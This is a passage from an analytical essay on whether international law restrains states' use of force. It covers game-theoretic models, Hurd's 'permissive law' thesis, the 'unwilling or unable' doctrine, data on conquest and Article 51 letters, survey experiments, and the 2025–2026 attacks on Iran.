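Norman and Trachtman prefer a strategy called *penance*. The offender must hold back for a time while its victim hits it, and then both return to restraint. With the payoffs above and one round of penance, the offender gets 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3. Restraint then requires 3 + 3*w* ≥ 5, so the weight *w* must be at least two-thirds. Penance is milder than the grim trigger, so it deters only more patient states, but the victim has good reason to carry it out.

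They see something like penance in the rules on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. An injured state may take countermeasures, which are otherwise illegal steps such as suspending a treaty, to make the offender stop and repair the damage. These measures must be proportionate to the injury.

The parallel is weaker for armed force, because the same rules forbid countermeasures that involve force. The victim of an illegal attack may defend itself, but it may not bomb the attacker later as punishment. So the retaliation that keeps the peace in the example would often be illegal. A victim that obeys the law has to rely on self-defence, sanctions or the Security Council.

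History offers some support for penance over the grim trigger. If states had followed a grim trigger, the ban on force would have collapsed for good after its first serious violation. Franck had counted many violations by 1970, but governments still invoked the ban. Iraq did something like penance for invading Kuwait, paying about 52 billion dollars in compensation by 2022. But it paid only after a coalition had defeated it and the Security Council had ordered it to, which Goldsmith and Posner would call coercion. The Soviet Union did no comparable penance for invading Czechoslovakia.

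In this model, law defines what counts as breaking the bargain and which punishments are fair. It also links one bargain to others, so states that trade, share intelligence and exchange diplomats can punish a violation in any of these areas. Norman and Trachtman argue that when governments treat a rule as law, they put the rest of their legal relations at stake. This is their answer to the idea of separate reputations, though they admit that only further research could show how separate those reputations are.

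Their argument shows that custom could restrain self-interested states, but they present no statistical evidence that it does. If players are patient enough, a repeated game can settle into almost any pattern, including one in which everybody strikes in every round. The model can therefore identify conditions that make obedience more likely, but it cannot predict that states will obey a rule.

Several of those conditions seem unfavourable to the ban on force. A successful first strike may destroy the victim's means of retaliation, a risk that trade partners seldom face. Norman and Trachtman also mention that some political scientists think states care about gains relative to their rivals. If each state in the example cared only about its lead, both would score 0 in peace and 0 in war, and a lone striker would score 5. The threshold would then be (5 − 0)/(5 − 0) = 1, so any state that valued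 the present even slightly more than the future would strike. Few states care only about their lead, but a government in a race for military dominance may come close.

In *The Limits of International Law Fifteen Years Later*, Posner and Goldsmith (2021) judged that their book had aged well. They said that its sceptical, social-scientific method had become normal and that the idealistic view of international law was "in shambles". They are right about the method, but their critics Guzman, Norman and Trachtman use it too. Turmoil in world politics is clearer evidence against the belief that states obey the law from duty than against a theory in which the law makes the consequences of violence worse for states and governments sometimes accept those consequences.

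### Whether law shapes what states want

Guzman, Norman and Trachtman all take a state's wants as given and ask how law affects what the state stands to lose by pursuing them. Other critics object that the law helps to form those wants. Harold Koh, an American international lawyer, argued in 1997 that states come to obey international rules by absorbing them into their own laws and institutions. Officials who have spent their careers applying a rule may no longer consider breaking it. Norman and Trachtman recognise that social rules can change preferences in this way, but leave this effect out of their model to keep it simple.

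A small change in preferences could have a large effect. Suppose officials and voters came to dislike unprovoked attacks, so that they valued a successful strike at 4 instead of 5. The threshold for restraint would fall from 0.5 to (4 − 3)/(4 − 1), or one-third. The endangered state's effective weight of 0.45 would then be above the threshold, so it would hold back.

Something similar may have happened in 1962, when Robert Kennedy opposed a surprise attack on Cuba because it would recall Pearl Harbor. He was considering what sort of country the United States should be, as well as how the Soviet Union might respond. But his objection drew on a moral and national memory, and he could have made it even if Article 2(4) had not existed.

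Goldsmith and Posner could fairly reply that other things have also changed what governments want. Modern economies have made conquered land less valuable, and nuclear weapons have made great-power war more frightening. If an analyst credits every peaceful preference to the law, the claim that law influences governments becomes as hard to disprove as the claim that it doesn't.

Goldsmith and Posner's scheme can miss the law's effect, however, when the law changes what a state wants. Suppose the law led a state to value a successful strike at less than 3. The state would no longer be tempted to attack a peaceful neighbour and would need no threat to hold it back. Goldsmith and Posner would classify its restraint as a coincidence of interest and conclude that the law had done nothing. Testing that conclusion would require knowing how the state came to want peace. Records of officials arguing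 over a strike that their lawyers opposed might help, as might surveys in which only some voters learn that a strike would be illegal.

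## Hurd's account of law as a source of permission for war

Ian Hurd, a political scientist at Northwestern University, argues that the Charter has made officials in strong states more willing to attack. Its ban on force is usually seen as an obstacle to governments that want to go to war. Hurd thinks the ban also helps these governments, because it supplies a reason for war that other people have already agreed to respect.

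### How a ban can give permission

Hurd reads Articles 2(4) and 51 of the UN Charter together, as rules that sort wars by the reasons for them. A government that can present its war as self-defence may tell allies, voters and neutral states that it is keeping the rules. Hurd writes that governments gain politically when they can make this case and lose politically when they cannot. In *Permissive Law on the International Use of Force* (2016), Hurd concludes that the Charter endorses war as much as it restrains it.

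Hurd's claim that law is a source of permission for war is about legitimacy. Modern rules against war cannot have given states more legal freedom, because until the end of the nineteenth century, according to a legal scholar whom Hurd quotes, most people believed that a state could go to war whenever it pleased. A government in 1880 justified its wars politically, by pointing to an unpaid debt or a border raid, and legal approval added little. Since 1945 the law has prohibited most wars, so legal approval does more to legitimize the remaining ones.

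Hurd expects governments to change the reasons they give for using force, but he makes no prediction about how many wars there will be. He calls the Charter "enormously successful" at changing those reasons, since nearly every government that uses force now cites self-defence. This is good evidence that the label is popular but weaker evidence that it makes war easier. Posner and Goldsmith would expect the label to be just as popular if it were cheap talk. Showing that it makes war easier would require an example of a government that would have held back without it, or of an ally that joined only because of the legal case.

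Two votes in the British House of Commons come close to such a test. In August 2013 David Cameron's government wanted to strike Syria over its use of chemical weapons and offered a humanitarian justification, and the Commons refused by 285 votes to 272. In December 2015 Cameron asked to bomb the armed group Islamic State in Syria, citing self-defence, and won by 397 to 223. Hurd's account could explain the different results, but so could other events between the votes. Islamic State had killed 130 people in Paris three weeks before the second vote, and an election had changed the membership of the Commons.

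Hurd contrasts his account with a liberal one and a realist one. The liberal scholar John Ikenberry holds that after 1945 the United States accepted rules limiting its own arbitrary use of power, and weaker states accepted its leadership in return. Hurd replies that the rules also add to the power of strong states. Realists, who explain world politics by power, tend to think law matters little when security is at stake. Hurd answers that governments would not work so hard on their legal cases if they gained nothing from them.

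Hurd's 2017 book, *How to Do Things with International Law*, applies the argument to torture and drones as well as war. It treats disputes about what the law permits as fights over the legitimacy that comes with being legal. Hurd told Newswise that he was asking what states do with the law, not why they obey or break it. His example was Crimea, which Russia annexed in 2014. Russia defended the annexation with legal arguments, and the United States opposed it with legal arguments of its own. Hurd accepted that experts might find one side's case stronger, but he was interested in how both governments used law as a political resource.

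### How the exception widened

Hurd argues that state practice has loosened nearly all of Article 51's limits on self-defence. If those limits had held, self-defence would give states little permission to go to war.

Some of the loosening concerns timing. Most lawyers now accept that a state may use force shortly before it is attacked. Governments have also claimed self-defence after an attack was over, as the United States did when it bombed Libya in April 1986, ten days after a bomb in a West Berlin nightclub killed American soldiers. Article 51 requires governments to stop fighting once the Security Council has acted, but they have not always done so. Hurd notes that the states defending Kuwait in 1990 and those attacking Afghanistan in 2001 did not stand aside for the Council, and that the Council affirmed their right to continue.

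Hurd also describes how states have widened what they may defend. Governments have claimed self-defence when rescuing citizens abroad, as Israel did at Entebbe. During the Cold War, both superpowers made the same claim when installing or protecting friendly governments, on the theory that outsiders must be behind any unwelcome change. NATO has described its own move "from a geographical to a functional understanding of security". Hurd concludes that a threat has in effect replaced an armed attack as the condition for using force, and that the "self" now includes a state's interests as well as its territory. He considers this close to the nineteenth-century practice of going to war over any serious harm to the sovereign.

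The claims on Hurd's list were received very differently. Anticipatory self-defence against an imminent attack has wide support. The claim that outsiders had threatened Czechoslovakia in 1968 persuaded hardly anyone beyond the Soviet Union's allies. The International Court of Justice rejected the United States' argument that it was defending El Salvador and its neighbours by arming rebels in Nicaragua. Hurd quotes the lawyer Jan Klabbers, who remarked that an act can hardly be illegal if "a healthy majority" of an organisation's members agrees with it. By that standard, only some of these claims changed the law.

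### Drone strikes and the "unwilling or unable" argument

The hardest case to place is the use of force against armed groups abroad. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States began using drones to kill suspected members of al-Qaeda and related groups in countries with which it was not at war, such as Yemen and Pakistan. Sometimes the local government consented. Where it did not, supporters of the strikes developed an argument that runs as follows:

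1. An armed group based in one country carries out an armed attack on another. Article 51 does not say that the attacker must be a state.
2. The victim looks to the government of the country where the group is based to stop it.
3. That government refuses, or lacks the means.
4. Force is now necessary, so the victim may strike the group there without the government's consent.

The last step is the most doubtful, because the bombs fall on the territory of a state that Article 2(4) protects and that may have attacked nobody. Supporters reply that if a government cannot stop attacks from its territory, it cannot expect the victim to endure them. The idea is at least as old as Britain's raid on the *Caroline*, which targeted rebels and their private supporters in American waters, not the American government.

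*Unwilling or Unable* (Deeks, 2012) gave the argument its fullest treatment. Ashley Deeks, a former State Department lawyer, noted that states and scholars had said almost nothing about what the test requires, such as how long a victim state must wait or how it should judge the other government's capacity. She thought this undercut the test's legitimacy, so she proposed that a victim state should seek consent first, ask the local government to act, give it time, and assess its abilities and plans reasonably. These conditions would make the argument harder to abuse, though the victim state would still apply them itself.

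Deeks also looked for evidence that states regarded the test as law and found no case in which they clearly said so, but within a few years some did. In September 2014 the United States told the Security Council that it was bombing Islamic State in Syria at Iraq's request, because Syria's government was unwilling or unable to deal with the group. In August 2015 a British drone killed Reyaad Khan, a British citizen fighting for Islamic State, near the Syrian city of Raqqa. Britain reported the strike as self-defence, saying that Khan had been planning attacks on the United Kingdom. Canada, Australia and Turkey sent letters about Syria with similar reasoning. Deeks's *Who Is on Board with "Unwilling or Unable"?* described the number of states that accept the argument as growing.

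Germany and Belgium gave a narrower argument for joining the campaign. They said Islamic State held territory that Syria's government no longer effectively controlled. Few armed groups hold territory this way, so other states had fewer chances to reuse the argument.

Many governments object to the "unwilling or unable" test itself. Syria protested against the strikes. Opinio Juris' *The Seemingly Inexorable March of “Unwilling or Unable” Through the Academy* (2015) criticized a new article defending the test for relying on Deeks's essay rather than state practice, and for ignoring the 22-member Arab League. At an informal meeting of Security Council members that Mexico convened in February 2021, China said that a state using force against an armed group abroad needs the consent of the country concerned. Mexico (2025) later circulated a paper at the UN explaining its position on Article 51.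 The paper cites "Bombable geographies", a history of the doctrine from the global South. Mexico had a practical reason to worry, since American politicians had been proposing strikes on drug cartels on its soil.

The Canadian international lawyers Brunnée and Toope argued in *Self-Defence Against Non-State Actors* (2018) that a few mainly Western states could not change the law in this way. They found that support for the test was neither consistent nor widespread enough to create a rule on the traditional view of custom. They also argued that a new rule must meet basic rule-of-law standards if states are to treat it as binding, and thought that the test's supporters had not addressed such concerns. Someone using what Corten calls the extensive method would give more weight to the states doing the bombing and might disagree, but would still have to explain why Germany and Belgium, which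 wanted to take part, avoided the broader claim.

Hurd wrote in 2016 that the legality of the American bombing in Syria would probably never be settled. That seems right, but it weakens his claim that the legal permission has grown. More governments certainly now make the legal argument for the bombing, but whether other states accept that argument is still disputed. Hurd could reply that a disputed argument is often enough, since Cameron, for example, had to persuade the House of Commons and not the Arab League.

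Widening the exception harms the governments that use it. In a memorandum leaked in 2013, the US Justice Department argued that a threat could be "imminent" without clear evidence of a specific attack in the immediate future. In *Drones and the International Rule of Law*, the American law professor Rosa Brooks (2013) pointed out that without independent courts, states depend on shared interpretations of such words to predict one another's conduct and hold each other to account. She thought that the legal theories behind the drone strikes were damaging these shared interpretations. This matters for Hurd's argument because calling a war lawful reassures nobody if every use of force can be called lawful. A strong state that wants its wars to look lawful therefore has some reason to keep the exception narrow.

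The United States nonetheless stretched self-defence again on 2 September 2025, when it destroyed a boat in the Caribbean that it said was carrying drugs, killing eleven people. President Trump wrote to Congress that governments in the region were unable or unwilling to deal with the traffickers. He concluded, in a passage quoted by Just Security, that the United States "must meet this threat to our citizens and our most vital national interests" by force in self-defence. This is almost exactly the wording Hurd predicted, because it cites vital interests where Article 51 refers to an armed attack. But lawyers who accept one extension of self-defence can evidently still reject the next. According to Just Security, several academics questioned the claim, including a professor who had defended the "unwilling or unable" argument. That argument at least starts from an armed attack, whereas drug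 smuggling is a different kind of crime.

### A rule that is hard to break

Hurd concludes from the widening of the exception that if self-defence means protecting a state's security, and the state itself decides what its security requires, then a government that fights for its security automatically complies with the Charter. He calls such a law *infrangible*, meaning that nobody can break it. Machiavelli wrote that a necessary war is just, and Hurd suggests that today Machiavelli could call it legal. Counting how often states comply would then be pointless, since following the law and following their interests would be the same thing.

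Like Hurd, Koskenniemi thinks that a government can always find a legal argument, but he attributes this to a contradiction that affects every rule and helps both sides. Hurd describes how strong states, through their practice, have moved the meaning of one rule towards what they wanted. This is closer to Koskenniemi's later work on structural bias. But Hurd could not accept Koskenniemi's 1989 claim that the law is useless for justifying what states do, because Hurd thinks the law's power lies in justification.

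The argument that the rule cannot be broken depends on who decides what a state's security requires, and Hurd is not consistent about this. He sometimes refers to the state's "self-understood" interest, which would mean that a sincere government can never break the rule. Elsewhere he sets a test that a government can fail. He says that the state must be "genuinely defending its essential needs", and that critics can defeat its claim by showing that the war was not necessary. He also denies that states can make anything lawful just by claiming that it is.

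The Security Council rejected Israel's justification for bombing Osirak, although the Israeli government probably did believe that an Iraqi bomb would endanger the country's existence. The International Court of Justice has also rejected the idea that a state may judge its own case. The United States had defended its attacks on Iranian oil platforms in the 1980s partly as protection of its essential security interests. In 2003 the Court held that the requirement of necessity is strict and objective and leaves the state no discretion.

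A 1996 opinion of the Court supports Hurd's account. The judges said they could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. They split seven to seven, and the president's casting vote decided the matter. Half the Court was thus willing to leave open the question on which Acheson had said there was no law. But this part of the opinion concerned only nuclear weapons and only cases where a state's survival was at stake, and the judges did not say that a government may declare for itself that its survival is in danger.

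Hurd's word "permission" describes the politics of the rule better than its meaning. In 1986, the International Court of Justice ruled in the Nicaragua case that the United States had broken the law. The United States then vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply with the judgment, so the Council could do nothing. A state with neither a veto nor an ally that has one is in a weaker position.

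### What the rule still forbids

Hurd says that the Charter rules out wars of expansion, retribution, spite, colonialism and humanitarian rescue, and the 2016 article adds honour and profit. He observes that no state today gives such motives for its wars and calls this persuasive evidence of the law's success. But governments may still have these motives without admitting to them. Hurd also thinks that the wish to appear lawful makes it harder for governments to do things for which they can find no legal argument.

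Debt collection has nearly disappeared as a reason for war. Britain, Germany and Italy blockaded Venezuela in 1902, partly over money it owed. Since then, creditors have found other ways to press governments, and a 1907 treaty restricted the use of force to recover debts. The change was well under way before the UN Charter, so the Charter is only partly responsible for it.

States still carry out reprisals, but they describe them as preventing further attacks. The Security Council condemned reprisals in 1964 as incompatible with the purposes of the UN. When the United States bombed Libya in 1986, it therefore said that it was preventing further attacks, though the timing suggested that it was retaliating for the last one. The rule against reprisals probably did not affect the raid itself, but it did affect the argument, because a government that claims to be preventing attacks has to offer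 evidence that more are coming.

Conquest is the most important use of force that the law excludes, and Russia has tested that ban. President Putin cited Article 51 when he invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and that September he declared four Ukrainian regions part of Russia. The ban did not protect Ukraine. Claiming self-defence gave Russia a public justification, but not the permission that Hurd thinks such claims provide. In October, 143 states voted in the UN General Assembly to condemn the annexation and five voted against. Russia can hold the land by force, but most governments will not recognise it as Russian, which makes conquest less valuable than it was before 1945. The ban is therefore a constraint, though it limits what a state can gain from a war more than it affects the decision to start one.

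Humanitarian uses of force pose the opposite problem for Hurd. On 14 April 2018 the United States, Britain and France fired missiles at three sites they linked to Syria's chemical weapons. Britain published a humanitarian justification, and none of the three presented the strikes to the Security Council as self-defence, which on Hurd's account is the only reason for force that the Charter approves. Yet the Council rejected a Russian draft condemning the strikes, by eight votes to three with four abstentions. Powerful states can apparently find support for force without the self-defence label that Hurd considers so valuable, at least for a limited strike on an unpopular government.

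### Peters's objections

President Macron told the European Parliament a few days later that the strikes had ended a system in which the side of the law had become the side of the weak. Anne Peters, a director of the Max Planck Institute for international law in Heidelberg, cites the remark in *How Not to Do Things with International Law* (2018), her review of Hurd's book. She calls the book provocative and compelling but rejects two of its main claims.

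She does not think that Hurd offers a real alternative to realism, and fears that he may unwittingly strengthen the view that international law is power politics in disguise. Hurd can partly answer that a realist of the kind he criticises would expect Cameron's legal case to make no difference to the Commons, while he would expect it to help. But a subtler realist could accept that legal arguments help, and count them among a state's sources of power, along with its money and missiles. That realist's view differs little from Hurd's if the content of the law always follows the wishes of the strongest.

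Peters also argues that what Hurd describes is at best rule *by* law, and perhaps a "travesty" of the rule of law. Under the rule of law, the government must obey the same rules as everyone else, whereas under rule by law it uses rules to control others and changes them when they get in its way. Hurd could reply that he is only describing how states behave, and that his description is deliberately unflattering. But he accepts that legal approval is worth having only because people widely believe in the rule of law, and they presumably believe in it because they think it binds governments. If they came to share his view of the law on force, a claim of self-defence would impress them much less.

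In *Kampf ohne Regeln*, an essay for the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, Peters (2025) worried that some governments no longer cared about appearing to follow the law. She wrote that Trump did not even try to find a legal justification when his government imposed tariffs in breach of treaties or deported foreigners. Such indifference would undermine Hurd's account more than any argument about realism, since a government that does not want legal approval gains nothing from the Charter's permission. However, her examples came from trade and migration. The same administration had told the Security Council in June that it bombed Iran in collective self-defence, and less than a month after her essay appeared it claimed self-defence again for sinking a boat.

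## Studies of whether legal argument changes decisions and opinion

Hurd and most of the other critics argued from individual wars, and a different choice of wars can lead to a different conclusion. Larger bodies of evidence can partly test their arguments. If Goldsmith and Posner are right, calling a war legal or illegal should make little difference to what states do. If Hurd is right, governments should have changed the reasons they give for war since 1945, and a good legal reason should win them support. Researchers have counted self-defence letters and conquests, and have run surveys to test whether people turn against a use of force when someone calls it illegal.

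### Article 51 letters and silence

*Quantum of Silence* (Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum, 2019), from Harvard Law School, has the fullest count of the letters in which governments report acts of self-defence to the Security Council. It catalogues more than 400 sent between October 1945 and the end of 2018, an average of five or six a year, though one war can produce many letters.

The letters show that governments often think a legal reason is worth giving, but Posner and Goldsmith would expect this as much as Hurd would. The number of governments that send no letter is more informative. O'Mahoney (2024), in *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War*, cites a finding that only 47 per cent of participants in wars between states after 1945 sought the Council's authorization, sent an Article 51 letter or did both. Hurd describes use of the self-defence label as much closer to universal. Both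 descriptions may be true, because a government can claim self-defence in a speech without writing to the Council. But a government that does so ignores an explicit duty in the Charter, which suggests that it cares more about the label than about the procedure.

The 47 per cent figure comes from *Off the Menu* (Irajpanah and Schultz 2021), a study of why states stopped declaring war. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal had found declarations in about 65 per cent of nineteenth-century wars and 9 per cent of those after 1945. Irajpanah and Schultz, who do not count domestic declarations of emergency, find none after 1945. Fazal thinks governments dropped declarations to avoid the growing burden of the laws on how to fight. Irajpanah and Schultz think that once the law banned war, a declaration became a sign of extreme aims. On both accounts, the law changed how governments went to war but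 did not stop them from doing so.

Most uses of force draw no public reply from other states. Some lawyers treat this silence as acceptance, as they have with Israel's raid on Entebbe, the closing of Iraqi airspace in the 1990s and the bombing of Islamic State in Syria. Lewis and colleagues found that scholars who rely on silence usually do so to support a wider right to use force. They concluded that no amount of silence has a clear legal effect, although certain qualified forms might count, and that lawyers should not presume these lightly.

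*Silence and the Use of Force in International Law* (2019), a summary of the three authors' work, explains that the UN apparently does not routinely tell its members about Article 51 letters. A government that never saw a letter can hardly have accepted the argument in it. Silence from one international body also does not rule out objections from another. The three authors' list of disputed cases includes Colombia's raid on a guerrilla camp in Ecuador in March 2008. The Security Council did not condemn the raid, but the Organization of American States declared within days that it had violated Ecuador's sovereignty.

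### Whether a right to strike earlier is spreading

Whether silence counts as acceptance matters greatly for any claim to a new right of preventive force. In a March 2026 paper for the Council of Europe, the lawyer Danae Azaria notes that several justifications governments have offered in recent decades go beyond the narrow reading of Article 51, and she attributes some of them partly to new technology.

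Currier (2023), in *After Action*, thinks the United States succeeded in loosening the requirement that a threat be imminent before a state may use force against it. In Currier's view, the country made little progress before the 2000s, but two decades of drone strikes and careful legal argument then produced a broader allowance than ever before for force against threats that a government calls imminent. Currier considers this dangerous because other states and armed groups are acquiring drones too.

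*International law is dead, long live international law* examines drone strikes by states other than the United States. It accepts that governments no longer agree on the rules and interpret them very differently, but calls the demise of those rules "overstated".

American practice is unusually permissive, so a change in it does not show that other states have changed theirs. Drone strikes are also an imperfect guide to preventive force against a state, because most of the groups targeted had already carried out attacks. American lawyers stretched the word "imminent" but kept it, which they would not have needed to do if the requirement had lapsed. To prove that preventive self-defence is spreading, one would have to show that governments openly endorse striking dangers that are not imminent. The Non-Aligned Movement's 2018 declaration on Article 51 is evidence against such a spread.

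### Conquest before and after the ban

Conquest is easier to measure than acceptance, because borders either move or stay where they are. Until the twentieth century, a state that won territory in war could lawfully keep it. In the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, which 63 states joined, governments renounced war as an instrument of national policy. The Yale law professors Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro credit the pact with ending the right of conquest and, largely, conquest itself. In an article that Gulf News published as *Outlawing war, it actually worked*, they gave figures from their study of every known case since 1816 in which a state acquired territory during a military conflict:

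| | 1816 to 1928 | Since the Second World War |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of conquest | About one every 10 months | About one every 4 years |
| Average area taken per year | 114,088 square miles | 5,772 square miles |
| A state's chance of suffering a conquest in a given year | 1.33 per cent | 0.17 per cent |

Each state's risk of being conquered fell further than the number of conquests did, partly because there are now more states. Hathaway and Shapiro emphasize that nearly all the land taken between 1929 and 1948 went back to its earlier owners, including Manchuria, which Japan had seized years before the world war began. The main exception was the Soviet Union, which kept large gains. Hathaway and Shapiro argue that the Allies treated 1928 as the dividing line because the law had changed that year.

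The historian Nicholas Mulder disputes the date. In *Trade, Statehood, and Conquest*, part of a review of Hathaway and Shapiro's book in Humanity, he points out that conquest had almost stopped by March 1921. He found just two transfers of territory that involved force in the seven years before the pact. The United States annexed Kingman Reef, a Pacific shoal, and Lithuania took the Klaipėda region on the Baltic, about 1,100 square miles in total. Hathaway and Shapiro's averages don't show this lull because they treat 1816 to 1928 as a single period.

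Mulder gives at least as much credit to the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, and more to world trade, because conquest returned when trade collapsed in the 1930s. The seven years after the First World War may have been quiet only because governments were exhausted, but a treaty cannot have caused a decline that came before it. The League's Covenant was also law, but it did not forbid war outright and in some cases only made states wait three months before fighting.

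Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, questions the other half of the comparison. He counted attempts at conquest as well as successes, and found that states had largely stopped trying to conquer whole countries but still tried to seize parts of them far more often than earlier researchers had recognised. One of those researchers, Mark Zacher, calculated that 27 per cent of territorial conflicts between 1951 and 2000 ended with a transfer of territory, compared with 67 to 90 per cent in earlier periods. According to O'Mahoney, Altman applied the same coding rules throughout and put the figure for the later period at 59 per cent.

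Altman argues that the method of conquest changed more than its frequency. Before 1945, an attacker often started a war and then occupied a large area. Now it is more likely to seize a small place quickly and hope that the victim will not fight for it, a tactic known as a *fait accompli*. Before 1980, 28 per cent of the territories that states tried to take had no inhabitants and 31 per cent had no garrison. After 1980, both figures were 60 per cent. Altman concludes that governments avoid aggression that might start a war but object much less to moving borders. He says most of the evidence that a norm protecting territory suppressed conquest "withers" under the new data.

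Altman's later work keeps to this view. The New Books Network page on his book *Taking Territory* (2026) gives a total of 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. The Economist used his data to report that *violent* bids for territory had fallen from roughly one a year to almost none. Much of his disagreement with Hathaway and Shapiro is therefore about what to count. Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands in 1982, for example, was an attempt at conquest, but Britain recaptured the islands, so Argentina gained no territory.

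Goldsmith and Posner could explain Altman's pattern without any law, by saying that states pick empty islands with no soldiers on them to avoid retaliation. O'Mahoney thinks the ban explains it. Because other states no longer accept victory in war as a source of rights, an attacker chooses something that looks less like a war, or calls the war something else. When India took Goa from Portugal in 1961, it presented the seizure as decolonisation, and most states soon accepted the result. Argentina tried a similar argument over the Falklands and failed.

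O'Mahoney's theory explains more of the evidence than its rivals, including the disappearance of declarations of war. It is also harder to refute, because it would be supported both when a state avoids an attack and when it disguises one. His best evidence concerns how governments act after the fighting ends, when fear of retaliation no longer explains much. He found 21 cases between 1932 and 2014 in which governments considered refusing to recognise the results of force, and in ten of them the refusal lasted. Only Turkey recognises the state set up in northern Cyprus after the Turkish invasion of 1974, and that state cannot trade directly with the European Union. Self-interest may play a part even here, since Greece and Cyprus are both members.

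None of this means that wars have become rarer. A 2019 analysis by the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, which O'Mahoney cites, found no steady long-run fall in the rate at which states start conflicts. This is a problem for Henkin's defence of the ban, but not for Hurd, who made no prediction about the number of wars.

### Survey experiments on legal criticism

Unlike counts of wars and letters, a survey experiment can show whether a legal argument persuaded anybody, because the researchers randomly choose who hears the argument and then compare the answers.

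Kreps and Wallace ran the best-known experiment on the use of force, reported in *International law, military effectiveness, and public support for drone strikes* (2016). They surveyed 2,394 Americans in September 2013, according to Peace Science Digest's *International Influence on U.S. Public Support for Drone Strikes*. Some respondents were asked whether they supported drone strikes without reading anything first. The others first read a short argument from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the United Nations or the campaign group Human Rights Watch. Each argument was about whether the strikes worked, whether they violated other countries' sovereignty or whether they did enough to protect civilians. The Joint Chiefs always defended the strikes, and the other two always criticised them.

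Kreps and Wallace report in OpenGlobalRights' *International law and US public support for drone strikes* that criticism on either of the two legal grounds lowered approval of drone strikes by 6 to 8 percentage points. Criticism of the strikes' effectiveness lowered it by about half as much, and the Joint Chiefs' arguments hardly changed opinion.

The result is evidence against the idea that legal argument has no effect, at least when the audience is voters. It supports Hurd less than it may seem to, because the government's assurance that the strikes were lawful won it little extra backing. But Americans had been hearing that assurance for years, and many in the comparison group may already have believed it.

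The results are also less certain than the sample size suggests, because three speakers and three arguments, plus the comparison group, split the sample into ten groups of about 240 people each. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of several points between two groups of that size, so the average effect is more reliable than the difference between legal and practical criticism. People who read that the strikes kill too many civilians may also object to the deaths without caring about the law. The sovereignty argument is a better test of whether people care about the law, and is also the closest to *jus ad bellum*.

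openDemocracy's *When it comes to drones, do Americans really care about international law?*, a reply to Kreps and Wallace, raised two further doubts. The survey did not ask people to compare drones with other options, such as sending soldiers, and it did not establish why they cared about the law. Dill and her colleague Livia Schubiger have tried to separate the possible motives in a survey of 3,000 Americans. People might support force because it works, because it violates few individual rights or because it meets the demands of international law. The motives are hard to tell apart when law and morality recommend the same thing. In a newer experiment, Dill, Myers and Schubiger (2025), in *A Matter of Principle*, asked Americans to judge imaginary interventions that differed in several respects at once, including whether the local population consented. They found that respondents did take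 a moral position, and did not just favour cheap interventions that were likely to succeed.

Approval by the Security Council is easier to separate from morality, because the same rescue can go ahead with or without it. Mazepus (2024), in *What drives support for armed humanitarian intervention?*, reports an experiment with more than 1,500 Dutch citizens that varied the Council's approval and the chance of success (80 or 20 per cent). Approval and a higher chance of success both raised support, but approval had the larger effect. But respondents may have taken approval as a sign that other countries would share the burden. Dutch people, whose country hosts the International Court of Justice, may also be unusually receptive to legal reasons.

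Hurd's theory is mostly about governments that defend themselves against criticism. Survey experiments published in 2025 tested how well such defences work by asking members of the American public and diplomats from around the world about foreign governments accused of military aggression or human rights abuses. Both groups became less willing to punish a government that denied the accusation or pleaded mitigating circumstances. A rebuttal from an international organisation could counter a denial but only partly undo the effect of other excuses. This is about as close as any experiment comes to testing Hurd's claim, since a government that pleads self-defence usually admits that it used force and argues about the circumstances.

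It also matters who makes the accusation. Chaudoin and Lim found that accusing a state of breaking the law made the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for war crimes and similar offences, more credible to respondents, but made the United States less credible. Some governments may not even want to look lawful. *Strategies of Contestation* describes how a populist government might use an alleged violation to remind its supporters that it puts its own citizens first. On Hurd's account, such a government would give up the advantage of looking lawful, but it may gain more by appealing to its supporters.

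Survey questions can also mislead the people answering them. *Breaking Bad?*, by Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen, shows that asking Americans for their preferences about war crimes leaves them with a worse understanding of what the law requires. People may infer that an act is permissible because a researcher treats it as a matter of preference. Good Authority points out that polls on drones usually describe the targets as suspected terrorists and leave out whether anyone has authorized the strikes, so they build the government's assumptions into the question.

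### From opinion to decisions

Even a reliable effect on public opinion would not show that the law changes what governments do. Mazepus cites experiments in which politicians tended to follow public opinion. Kreps and Wallace claim more narrowly that public opinion affects how long a government can keep using force more than whether it starts. If so, the law would have some influence over a drone campaign that lasts for years but very little over an overnight raid.

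Researchers cannot see most of the decisions that would settle whether legal argument changes what governments do. A government that drops a plan because its lawyers object sends no Article 51 letter and takes no territory, so studies that count those letters or seizures miss it. The record may surface when archives open decades later, as it did for the Cuban quarantine, but even with those notes researchers could not separate the legal reasons from the political ones.

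Governments may also obey the law because they expect to gain from it. In *Law as "Friction"*, Schmitt and Jensen (2026) argue that it is a mistake to treat compliance merely as a constraint when assessing war. They mostly discuss how armies behave once a war has begun, so their argument applies only indirectly to the decision to start one.

The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026. Middle East Eye's *Most Americans disapprove of the war on Iran, poll shows* (2026) reported a Reuters/Ipsos survey, conducted as the attack began, in which 27 per cent of Americans approved and 43 per cent disapproved. When the University of Maryland Critical Issues Poll asked whether the war was legal under international law, 19 per cent said yes, 39 per cent said no and 40 per cent did not know. Among Republicans, 45 per cent thought it legal, compared with 4 per cent of Democrats.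 Given this 41-point gap, many people had probably decided what they thought of the president's war before they considered the law, but a legal argument could still persuade those who did not know.

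## The legal case for attacking Iran and how it was received, 2025 to 2026

The American government set out its legal case for attacking Iran in letters to the Security Council in June 2025 and March 2026, and in a longer statement in April 2026. Its lawyers changed the argument over time, and by the April statement they no longer claimed that Iran had been about to attack. Most specialists thought the attacks were illegal, while many friendly governments supported them or avoided the legal question.

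### The attacks

On 13 June 2025 Israel bombed nuclear sites, air defences and missile forces in Iran, and targeted senior commanders and nuclear scientists. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency had found Iran in breach of its inspection duties the day before, and American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet in Oman on 15 June. On 22 June the United States joined the attack, bombing nuclear facilities at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. President Trump said the American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. The fighting stopped on 24 June.

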